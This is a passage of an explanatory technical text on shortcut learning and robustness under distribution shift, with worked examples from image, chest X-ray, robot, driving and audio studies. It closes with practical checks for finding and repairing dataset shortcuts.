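| OpenAI's data | 0.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 75.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 79.2 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-g/14 (larger) | 9× | 78.5 |

Training on DataComp-1B instead of LAION-2B raised accuracy by 6.1 points. Keeping LAION-2B but training a larger network with nine times the compute raised it by 5.4. The researchers made DataComp-1B by filtering a larger pool of images, and training on it gave accuracy 6.9 points higher than training on the whole pool, so discarding most of the images helped. These results show that the choice of data matters for accuracy, but they are not evidence about effective robustness. They are also not evidence that diversity itself helps, because strict filtering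 can make a dataset less varied.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models at different stages of training to see how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining text shifted this relationship substantially. Changing the model's size, the usual optimiser settings or the architecture, from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text very differently, had very little effect.

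Their direct comparison of models with about 420 million parameters shows the size of the effect. The table gives the average loss on the test questions, where lower is better.

| Pretraining text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the architecture made a difference of at most 0.16, while changing the text made a difference of up to 0.87. But the models were small, and a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. The researchers also found that some existing models departed from the pattern. These models used the same weights to represent input words and to predict output words, which suggests that some details of the learner may matter.

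### The same images with a different training method

If robustness depends mostly on the data, clever training methods should add little when the data stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this in 2020 with DomainBed, a software library for comparing methods on data from unfamiliar sources. Bell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, can be surprisingly robust when researchers tune its settings well.

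A new method can look better than a baseline just because researchers tuned it more. Suppose a method's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 random settings will score about 1.9 points above the average. If researchers try 20 settings for their own method and one for the baseline, they will tend to find an improvement of about that size even if the two methods are equally good.

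Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues. Many need labels for each training example's group, such as waterbirds on land.

The simplest approach, group balancing, either shows the network all groups equally often or weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's size. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as each of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. In the balanced data, the background no longer predicts the label. GroupDRO, a more elaborate method, adjusts the weights throughout training, giving more to the groups with the highest current loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

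| Dataset | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO | Best of the 22 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.6 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 85.4 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 74.2 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 |

Balanced sampling is never more than 2.4 points behind the best method in this table. Even that comparison favours the best method, because it is picked separately for each dataset and is usually a different one. Across the nine datasets for which Bell and colleagues report both, balanced sampling averages 72.4% and GroupDRO 71.6%.

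It is debatable whether the data or the learner deserves credit for this improvement. The engineers collect no new images, so formally they change only the training method. But balancing works by imitating a dataset in which the cue and the label are unrelated. It cannot provide the variety of such a dataset, because it adds no new birds to the 56 waterbirds on land, and a large network can still memorise those.

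Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed an even smaller change in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train the network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its final linear layer, and retrain that layer on balanced data. This can work because they found that ordinary training often teaches a network the intended features even when its answers depend mostly on a spurious cue. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, had the highest worst-group accuracy of the 22 methods on CelebA, at 87.8%.

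The method does not work equally well everywhere, however. In an earlier set of published results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, it ranked first on Waterbirds and second from last on NICO++. They suggest that spurious cues make some datasets much harder than others. To measure this, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with balanced weights, and compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst group:

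K = log (probability from the balanced model / probability from the ordinary model)

K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, so balancing helps on both. It is −0.47 for NICO++, where the worst group must be difficult for some reason other than imbalance. K measures the benefit of balancing, so we would expect it to help predict where similar methods will work. It is still useful to engineers, who can calculate it for their own data before choosing a method.

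*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares the effect of changing the method with the effect of pretraining. On datasets with controlled changes, two versions of CausIRL, a method designed for new conditions, scored 57.6% and 64.2% when the networks were trained from scratch, and 80.8% and 82.0% when they were pretrained. Pretraining added 18 to 23 points and narrowed the gap between the two versions from 6.6 points to 1.2. Spurious correlations were harder to handle than the other kinds of change, even when several of the others occurred together.

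### What the design of a network can rule out

Most of these comparisons use learners that easily pick up similar cues. The results can be very different when a network's design rules out a shortcut. In the stars and moons example, the convolutional network could hardly use a rule based on position, because it averages over the whole canvas. Placing the shapes at random in the training images would also have removed the shortcut, but the convolutional network did not need this.

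A network's design can also prevent it from learning the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a modified ResNet-50 that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of an image. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so small patches contain a lot of information about the class. After training on the repainted images, it scored only 10.0% on new repainted images, compared with 79.0% for the normal ResNet-50. Removing texture from the training data could not make this network use outlines, because its patches are too small to show them.

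Standard architectures can also differ greatly in robustness. Feuer and colleagues compared VGG-16, from 2014, with VOLO, a 2021 model that uses a modified form of attention. Both were trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet images. VOLO scored 55.0% on sketches and 70.7% on a set of difficult photographs, while VGG-16 scored 25.1% and 19.5%. The models differ in many ways besides attention, so the comparison does not identify the cause, but it does contradict the claim that only data affects robustness.

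They controlled the data more carefully in their 100-class experiments. The next table compares a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. Each pair of figures gives held-out accuracy and average accuracy on four shifted tests, in per cent.

| Training images | ResNet-50: held-out / shifted | Vision transformer: held-out / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 from ImageNet's 100 classes | 87.0 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 25.6 |
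| About 1.2 million from all 1,000 ImageNet classes | 95.6 / 50.5 | 94.2 / 47.4 |
| About 1.2 million from several sources, 100 classes | 90.8 / 65.5 | 82.3 / 46.4 |
| About 2.4 million from several sources, 100 classes | 92.7 / 70.2 | 87.8 / 57.6 |

The datasets in the two middle rows have about the same number of images. Moving from ImageNet to the mixed sources lowered the ResNet's held-out accuracy by 5 points but raised its accuracy on shifted tests by 15. The same change did not improve the vision transformer's accuracy on the shifted tests. The mixed set also contains more images of the 100 classes being tested, so its variety may not be the only reason for the ResNet's gain. Still, the results show that the benefit of a dataset can depend on the network.

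The ranking of architectures also depends on the amount of data. The ResNet was clearly ahead in the smaller experiments, but after pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet, the two networks scored 53.8% and 54.3% on the shifted tests. Among more than 650 existing models, 60 of the 100 most robust were vision transformers, even though the collection contained more convolutional models.

Vision transformers can also do better than other architectures when training data is limited. In the driving study, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, networks learned from a few drives in one rural summer setting. In unfamiliar conditions, a fully connected network succeeded 36.9% of the time, a convolutional one 40.4% and a vision transformer 57.2%. Giving the transformer image features from a large pretrained model raised its success rate to between 84.0% and 88.5%. The architecture mattered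 a great deal, but less than the pretrained features, which carry information from a much larger set of images.

### Pretraining combines both sides

A pretrained model differs from others in both the images it has seen and the task it learned from them, so it is hard to attribute the benefits of pretraining to either one. *CNS-Bench* (2025) separates these effects better than most studies. It tests a single vision transformer architecture on images with gradually stronger changes, such as added snow. Pretraining on a larger labelled dataset improved robustness. Changing the learning task to a self-supervised one, which uses images without labels, improved it even more for the same training data and model size.

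*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranks models by their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and models trained with language take 14 of the top 15 places. The best of them scored 87%, compared with 79% for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. The paper attributes part of this lead to language. However, it compares existing models whose training images differ, and in controlled experiments by Fang and colleagues, the advantage of language disappeared when the images were the same.

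Model size also has an inconsistent effect on robustness. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), larger CLIP models are generally less robust to common image changes than smaller ones, while larger DINOv2 models, which learned from images alone, are more robust. The two families differ in both training data and training task, so either could explain the difference.

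### A robot that ignores its instructions

The clearest recent example of a model's design mattering more than its training data comes from robot control. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (Tsai, Jhang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that pick up an object and place it somewhere in response to a written instruction. The models controlling such robots often fail when the instruction names a different object in a familiar scene, because they repeat the movement they learned for that scene. In training, the scene predicts the right movement, so a model can learn the shortcut of ignoring the instruction.

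Tsai and colleagues gave GR00T-N1.6, a pretrained robot model, the location of the target object or of the place to put it. They tried several methods, and the most successful adds a small network that receives the distance and direction from the robot's gripper to the target in three dimensions and passes its output directly to the part of the model that generates movements. The table gives success rates in per cent, and all the versions in it trained on the same 69 tasks.

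| How the model receives the target's location | Different target named | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| 2D coordinates in the instruction | 42.5 | 31.7 |
| 3D coordinates in the instruction | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| 2D location, sent directly to the movement generator | 47.7 | 37.8 |
| 3D direction and distance, sent directly to the movement generator | 77.5 | 60.2 |

Under familiar conditions, the original model succeeded 93.5% of the time and the best version 96.0%, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. When the researchers repeated the comparison with only 20 training tasks, the best version did better than every other version had with 69.

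The additional tasks still improved every version, including the best one. The original model had less information than the others, which received the target's exact location from the simulator. A fairer comparison includes only the versions that received a location, and the best design still led those by a wide margin. However, the experiment covers only a modest range of data, so it does not show whether thousands of varied tasks would have taught the original model to follow its instructions.

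### When each side matters more

How much the data and the learner each affect robustness depends partly on what researchers vary. Fang and colleagues compared very different image collections but fairly similar learners, and found that data mattered most. Feuer and colleagues included architectures from 2014 and 2021, and found large differences between learners. Neither result establishes how much data matters relative to the learner in general.

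The data matters more than the learner when the wrong rule scores higher on it. In the original cow and camel photographs, the background rule is right 95% of the time and the shape rule 90%, so a better optimiser or a more flexible network will only find the background rule more reliably. The engineers have to change the photographs or how much weight each one gets in training. If they give equal total weight to cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, the background rule's weighted accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. This requires no new photographs, but the engineers must know the background of each one and have enough cows on sand and camels on grass. A set of 10,000 photographs would contain about 500 of these exceptions.

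Data also matters more when the new conditions contain something the model has had little chance to learn. CLIP needed renditions in its training set to recognise them well, and tens of millions of additional photographs were a poor substitute.

The learner matters more than the data when several rules fit the data equally well. The images of stars and moons contain no evidence that shape is a better guide than position, so the choice between them depends on the network. The learner also matters more when the data contains enough exceptions but ordinary training uses them poorly, which is why balancing and last-layer retraining can help so much on Waterbirds and CelebA. With a small dataset, a suitable architecture can also make up for missing examples.

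A tailored design requires knowing what the model should ignore or use. The designers of convolutional networks knew that an object's position rarely changes what it is, and Tsai and colleagues knew that a robot needs the direction and distance to its target. Group balancing requires similar knowledge about each training example. When nobody has identified the misleading cue, engineers can still collect data from more sources, but the added data will remove the shortcut only if some of those sources happen to break the link between the cue and the label.

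## When adding data does not help

A new source of data can break the link between a cue and the label, but it can also create one. Zoo photographs helped with the cows and camels because the ground at the zoo was unrelated to the species, though only once the photographs passed the 11% threshold. If one label is much more common in the new source than in the old one, anything that identifies the source also helps to predict the label.

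### How a second hospital creates a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 40% of the patients at A have a disease that 2% of the patients at B have. A network cannot detect the disease, but it can tell the two hospitals' images apart, perhaps because their machines produce slightly different shades of grey. It gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score.

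To find the AUC, compare random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, counting a tie as half. Of the 420 sick patients, 400 (95.2%) come from A. Of the 1,580 healthy ones, 980 (62.0%) come from B. A random pair therefore has a 59.1% chance of combining a sick patient from A with a healthy one from B, which the network ranks correctly. It has a 39.1% chance of containing two patients from the same hospital, who tie:

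AUC = 0.591 + 0.391/2 = 0.79

Within either hospital, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. A model trained only on hospital A's images could not have learned this rule, because the hospital becomes a cue only when the engineers pool the data.

A network that can detect some evidence of disease in X-rays will combine that evidence with the hospital the image came from. The odds of disease are 0.40/0.60 at A and 0.02/0.98 at B, so they are about 33 times as high at A. If a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds by ten, the network should give a patient with that shadow an 87% probability of disease at A and 17% at B. These figures are correct for those two hospitals, but at a third hospital whose machines resemble B's, the network would still give 17%, however common the disease is there.

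### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

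The study trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

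The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital, without using their X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

Differences in how sick the patients were may also explain some of the high pooled score. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images reached 0.862 on the pooled test, although it could not have learned from them that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their lungs may simply be easier to tell from those of healthy NIH patients.

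The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana, so these results do not show that pooling did harm. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the three networks overlap widely.

A separate network trained to recognise the hospital system was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, and these markers differed between hospitals. Removing the markers would not have hidden the source, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

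They then tested whether unequal disease rates cause a network to use this information. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the two rates, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
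|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the two training hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its AUC clearly rose at the training hospitals and fell at Indiana. The fall is less certain because each Indiana figure has a margin of roughly 0.09 either way, but all four unequal sets gave a lower result there than the equal one. The amount of data and the number of hospitals were the same in every row, so the relation between hospital and disease is the likely cause.

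### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital harms a classifier's performance. They used four public collections with about 650,000 chest X-rays in total. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they trained one network on data from the first hospital and another on data from both. They tested each network on four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies.

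Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or about 43%. This is surprising because half the test groups came from the added hospital, so the new data made the training set more like the test set. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital had come from having more images.

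The errors suggest that the networks were using the hospital to predict disease. A rule based only on the hospital would be right about sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare. In 37 of the 47 cases where extra data hurt, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the others. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the signs of disease are faint.

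A shifted threshold may explain part of the harm, which tended to be greater when the added hospital had less disease than the original one. Adding many healthy patients makes a network less likely to classify any patient as sick, which lowers accuracy on sick patients even if the network cannot identify the hospital. The worst-group accuracies were very low to begin with (the median for pneumonia was 16%), so these networks were already missing many cases.

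Compton and colleagues also equalised the disease rates by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease. This improved on the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but training on both hospitals then beat training on the original alone in only 33 of them. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it removed useful images.

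Balancing the training set so that disease is equally common on every scanner can also fail if the network cannot identify the scanner. For example, a haze on an X-ray may come from disease or from an old scanner. A network that can identify the scanner can allow for this. Otherwise, its best guess depends on how common old scanners were in the training set, and that guess can be wrong where they are more or less common.

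### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most research on shortcuts uses datasets with one known misleading cue, but real images often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) reports that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increase reliance on another. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, in which a classifier must separate urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands on an urban or country background beside an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, and both are misleading in only 0.25%.

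Log-odds can explain how fixing one cue causes new errors. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels also carry a photographer's tag that, like the background, matches the label 95% of the time. The engineers then paste every animal onto a random background but leave the tags unchanged. The table shows the probability an ideal model gives to "cow" for a cow with a clear cow-like shape.

| Cues in the photograph | Original training set | Random backgrounds |
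|---|---|---|
| Only the tag is misleading | 90% | 32% |
| Only the background is misleading | 90% | 99.4% |
| Both are misleading | 2.4% | 32% |

The tag contributes the same 2.94 to the log-odds in both training sets. Previously, a grass background cancelled out a misleading tag, so the shape decided the result. Now only the shape opposes the tag, and it contributes just 2.20, so the tag outweighs it. In a neural network, the weight on the tag may also grow, because the background no longer suppresses learning of the tag.

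In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that the same rule holds for a simple linear model. Randomising another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, but it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory and run the experiments.

Its test on photographs used birds on land or water, with a watermark across some of the images. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose by much more, from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. Engineers who can fix only one shortcut should usually still do so, then check the groups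 affected by the others.

The edited images must also keep the right labels. In the version with random backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class without changing the label. Such edits make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label but leave the watermark as reliable as before.

### Variety in the wrong property

In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to separate cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border. Randomising four of the cues gave no protection against the other four. When only some of these remaining cues were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42 percentage points. The animals were hard to recognise in these small images, which made the network unusually likely to rely on the artificial cues.

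Compton and colleagues also gave the hospital networks a good deal of variety that could not help, by randomly flipping, rotating and cropping the X-rays during training. This makes a network less sensitive to the position of the lungs, but it does not remove the features that identify the hospital. In a separate test, a network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray identified which of the four hospitals it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

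A much larger dataset may repeat the same cue. Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the test set do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model labelled many other objects as cartons.

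CLIP models were much less affected, losing 4 to 5 points in most cases, but the watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. The researchers found the same kind of watermark on carton images in LAION, the web collection used to train some of these models. Training on two billion images had not removed the link between watermarks and cartons, because carton sellers put watermarks on their pictures across the web.

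### Mixing sources can dilute the best one

A source of training data can help much more with one kind of new data than with another. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on captioned images from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source gave the most robustness on every test. Shutterstock was best for sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

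Mixing data from different sources did not combine these strengths. The researchers compared training on 15 million images from Flickr, 15 million from LAION, and a mixture containing half of each set. The mixture gave effective robustness between that of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. The pattern was the same with all 30 million images, so having fewer images from each source did not cause it.

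This qualifies the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that a diverse training distribution made CLIP robust. Which images the distribution contains seems to matter more than how many sources they come from. The later experiments on renditions suggest one possible reason. If LAION contains more drawings than Flickr does, adding Flickr photographs lowers the share of drawings in the training data. The additional images can still raise accuracy, and a mixture is a reasonable hedge for engineers who do not know what kind of images the model will be used on.

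### One, two and three driving conditions

The driving study, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, also shows where added training conditions helped and where they did not. Its system steers a car in a simulator, so it is not a classifier. The researchers first trained it on dry summer days in the countryside, then added summer nights in the countryside, and finally added dry summer days in town. The table gives success rates in per cent.

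| Test condition | One training condition | Two (with night) | Three (with night and town) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, dry summer day (familiar) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Town, rainy summer day | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Town, rainy summer day, with animals | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |
| Countryside, autumn day | 96.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Countryside, spring day | 98.2 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Countryside, snowy winter day | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
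| Countryside, summer night, with animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |

Success on the familiar condition hardly changed. Driving in a rainy town improved only when the training set included a town, which suggests that the content of the new data mattered more than the number of conditions. Night training did not fit this pattern, since it raised success in a dry town by almost 10 points but did not help with animals at night. With 100 simulated drives per condition, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

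### Independence from the label

The hospital, watermark and background cases all depend on whether the cue is independent of the label, meaning that the probability of each label is the same for every value of the cue. The number of sources does not determine independence. The table extends the example of hospitals A and B to other datasets in which every hospital supplies the same number of X-rays.

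| Hospitals | Disease rates | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% at both | 0.50 |
| 2 | 40% and 2% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 100% and 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 21% at all ten | 0.50 |
| 10 | Spread evenly from 3% to 39% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 40% at five, 2% at the other five | 0.79 |

Data from ten hospitals can contain just as strong a shortcut as data from two. The row with rates of 100% and 0% resembles the COVID-19 datasets that took positive and negative X-rays from different hospitals. Extra hospitals might make the shortcut harder to learn, since a network has to recognise each one separately, but networks identify hospitals so easily that this probably offers little protection.

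Even if every hospital had the same rate of pneumonia, a network could still learn from other cues. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even in data from this one hospital, the machine is linked to the disease.

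## How to find a shortcut in a dataset and repair the data

The researchers found the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai only because they looked through the images by hand. A standard set of checks makes finding such problems less dependent on luck.

| Check | What it needs | What it produces | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each class to its sources | Records of where, when and how people collected each example | A count of every label at every source | Labels that are more common at some sources | Differences that nobody recorded |
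| Remove duplicates, then split | All the examples, with patient or author identifiers | Training and test sets with no items or people in common | Scores inflated by memorised examples | Cues that recur in different examples |
| Train partial-input baselines | One part of each input, and the labels | An accuracy to compare with chance | Clues in that part | Clues that need two parts together |
| Split by source, site or time | Source names or dates | A score on sources absent from training | Cues specific to one source | Cues that all the sources share |
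| Report results by subgroup | A group label for each test example | A score for each group | Failures that the average hides | Groups that nobody labelled |
| Test matched pairs | Test examples and a careful editor | The share of pairs with both answers right | Reliance on the edited property | Properties that nobody edited |
| Retest on independent data | New examples that other people collected | A change in accuracy | Accidents of the original collection | Cues that the new collection repeats |

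### Sources, duplicates and splits

The first check is to compare how often the label occurs in images from each source, which requires no model. PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, contains images from two makes of scanner. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks on it to detect a collapsed lung. In their training data, 270 of the 43,047 images from the Philips scanner were positive, but only 36 of the 43,413 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner were. In the test data, 74 of the 77 positive images came from the Philips scanner, compared with about half of the negative ones. Ranking the test images by scanner alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.73.

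Such a count requires the collectors' records, which many do not publish. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. Of the 21 that sampled the real world directly, 13 lacked information about who captured the data, where and when.

Engineers should remove duplicates before they split the data. If every photograph has one copy and 80% of the files go into the training set at random, about 80% of the test photographs will have their copy in the training set. Removing duplicates within each set afterwards would leave these pairs in place. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding cropped or recompressed ones requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. Images of the same patient also need to stay in the same set, so Sourget and colleagues split PadChest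 by patient.

A split by source keeps a whole hospital, website or year out of training. Choosing what to keep out means guessing which cue matters, so several splits are worth trying. In the fake-news example, splitting by date barely changed the scores, while splitting by topic lowered them sharply.

### How to use a partial-input baseline

To build a partial-input baseline, engineers train a model with the real labels on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine them. They then compare its held-out accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. In an early dataset of questions about images, a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever a question began with "Do you see a". With photographs, engineers can cover the object and train on what remains. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models performed well on PadChest chest X-rays with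 the lungs removed, although a clinical expert could not make a diagnosis from them.

As with the medical questions, a baseline score above chance does not prove that a model with the full input takes a shortcut. A dataset can also contain a shortcut when the baseline scores at chance. Suppose a watermark means "cat" in bright photographs and "dog" in dark ones, and all four combinations are equally common. A baseline given only the watermark or only the brightness will score 50%, but a model given both can score 100%. A weak baseline can also miss a clue that a stronger model would find. When the baseline is a large vision-language model, testers should leave out the image without telling the model, since asking it to guess can lower its score.

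### Choosing the groups

PadChest also shows that testing the wrong subgroups can miss a shortcut. The network trained on images from both scanners had an AUC of 0.796. Its AUC was similar for men (0.794) and women (0.802), but much lower when the test results were split by scanner (0.636 for Philips and 0.525 for Imaging Dynamics).

Both scanner figures are well below the overall figure, probably because the network could raise its overall score by recognising the scanner, as with the pooled hospitals. The Imaging Dynamics figure is based on only three positive images and is nearly worthless by itself, but the Philips figure is based on 74, so its drop is much harder to dismiss.

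### Matched pairs

A contrast set consists of matched pairs of test examples that differ in one property. An editor might replace a cow with a camel and leave the grass alone, so that the correct label changes. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both pictures correctly. A model that uses only the background will answer "cow" twice, so it gets 50% of the pictures right but none of the pairs. Guessing randomly between the two labels would get 25% of the pairs right. Editors can also change the grass to sand and check that the model's answer stays the same.

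Making good pairs takes time and often expert knowledge, and an edit can leave traces, such as a sharp edge around a pasted animal. When editing is impractical, researchers can compare groups of examples with and without a cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did this for five sounds that each often occur with a second sound. For each, they trained one classifier on clips with the second sound and another on clips without it, then tested each classifier on both kinds of clip. The table gives the average of the percentage accuracies on the target sound and on all other sounds, so guessing would score 50.

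| Target and second sound | Trained without it: tested without | Trained without it: tested with | Trained with it: tested without | Trained with it: tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 89.9 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Dog, clock | 85.6 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| Bird, wind | 76.2 | 84.5 | 71.3 | 88.9 |
| Car, male speech | 80.7 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 89.7 |
| Liquid, female speech | 82.9 | 82.9 | 57.9 | 84.7 |

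Bolaños and colleagues compare the last two columns and conclude that the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, all except the clock. But the target clips in the two tests are different recordings, so one set may be easier. We can check this using the classifiers trained without the second sound. For liquids, the classifier trained this way did equally well on both tests, so the other classifier's 27-point loss is good evidence of a shortcut. For birds, it did 8 points better on the windy clips, which suggests that about half of the 18-point loss arose because those recordings were easier. For applause, the clips with laughter seem to have been harder, so the 7.5-point loss probably understates the shortcut's effect. Most of these scores are uncertain by 6 or 7 points either way.

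Testing on independently collected data is the broadest test, but its results are the hardest to trace to a particular cause because many things change at once. When two datasets have the same labels, Zhao and colleagues suggest training a model on each and testing it on the other. If the models do about as well on the other dataset as on their own, the datasets are probably similar, though both may still contain the same misleading cue.

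### Repairing a benchmark by balancing its answers

*NeuroQA* is a benchmark of 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain scans from 12,977 people. Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) generated the questions from 203 templates, such as "Is the lesion located in the parietal lobe?" In the first version, a model could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing a scan.

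Much of this came from templates whose questions mostly had the same answer. If "yes" is correct for 90% of a template's questions, a model that always answers "yes" to them scores 90%. Abbasi and colleagues removed templates in which one answer accounted for more than 95% of cases, and removed some questions from templates in which it accounted for 70% to 95%. They then balanced "yes" and "no" for each template within each of the 12 source datasets, and spread the correct multiple-choice options evenly over the four positions.

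They also removed the names of the source datasets from the questions, because some specialise in a single disease. A question that names a Parkinson's study, for example, gives away a likely diagnosis. Finally, they split the questions by person, so that nobody's scans appear in both the training and test data.

After these repairs, accuracy without images fell to 44.6%, against 39.5% for random guessing. The next table compares this with other medical benchmarks. The score without images is the higher of two baselines, one from Gemini-2.5-Pro without the image and the other from always giving the most common answer for the question's template. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the baseline covers.

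| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Without images (%) | Share of the distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA, yes-or-no questions | 50.0 | 63.3 | 27% |
| MedBookVQA | 25.0 | 49.2 | 32% |
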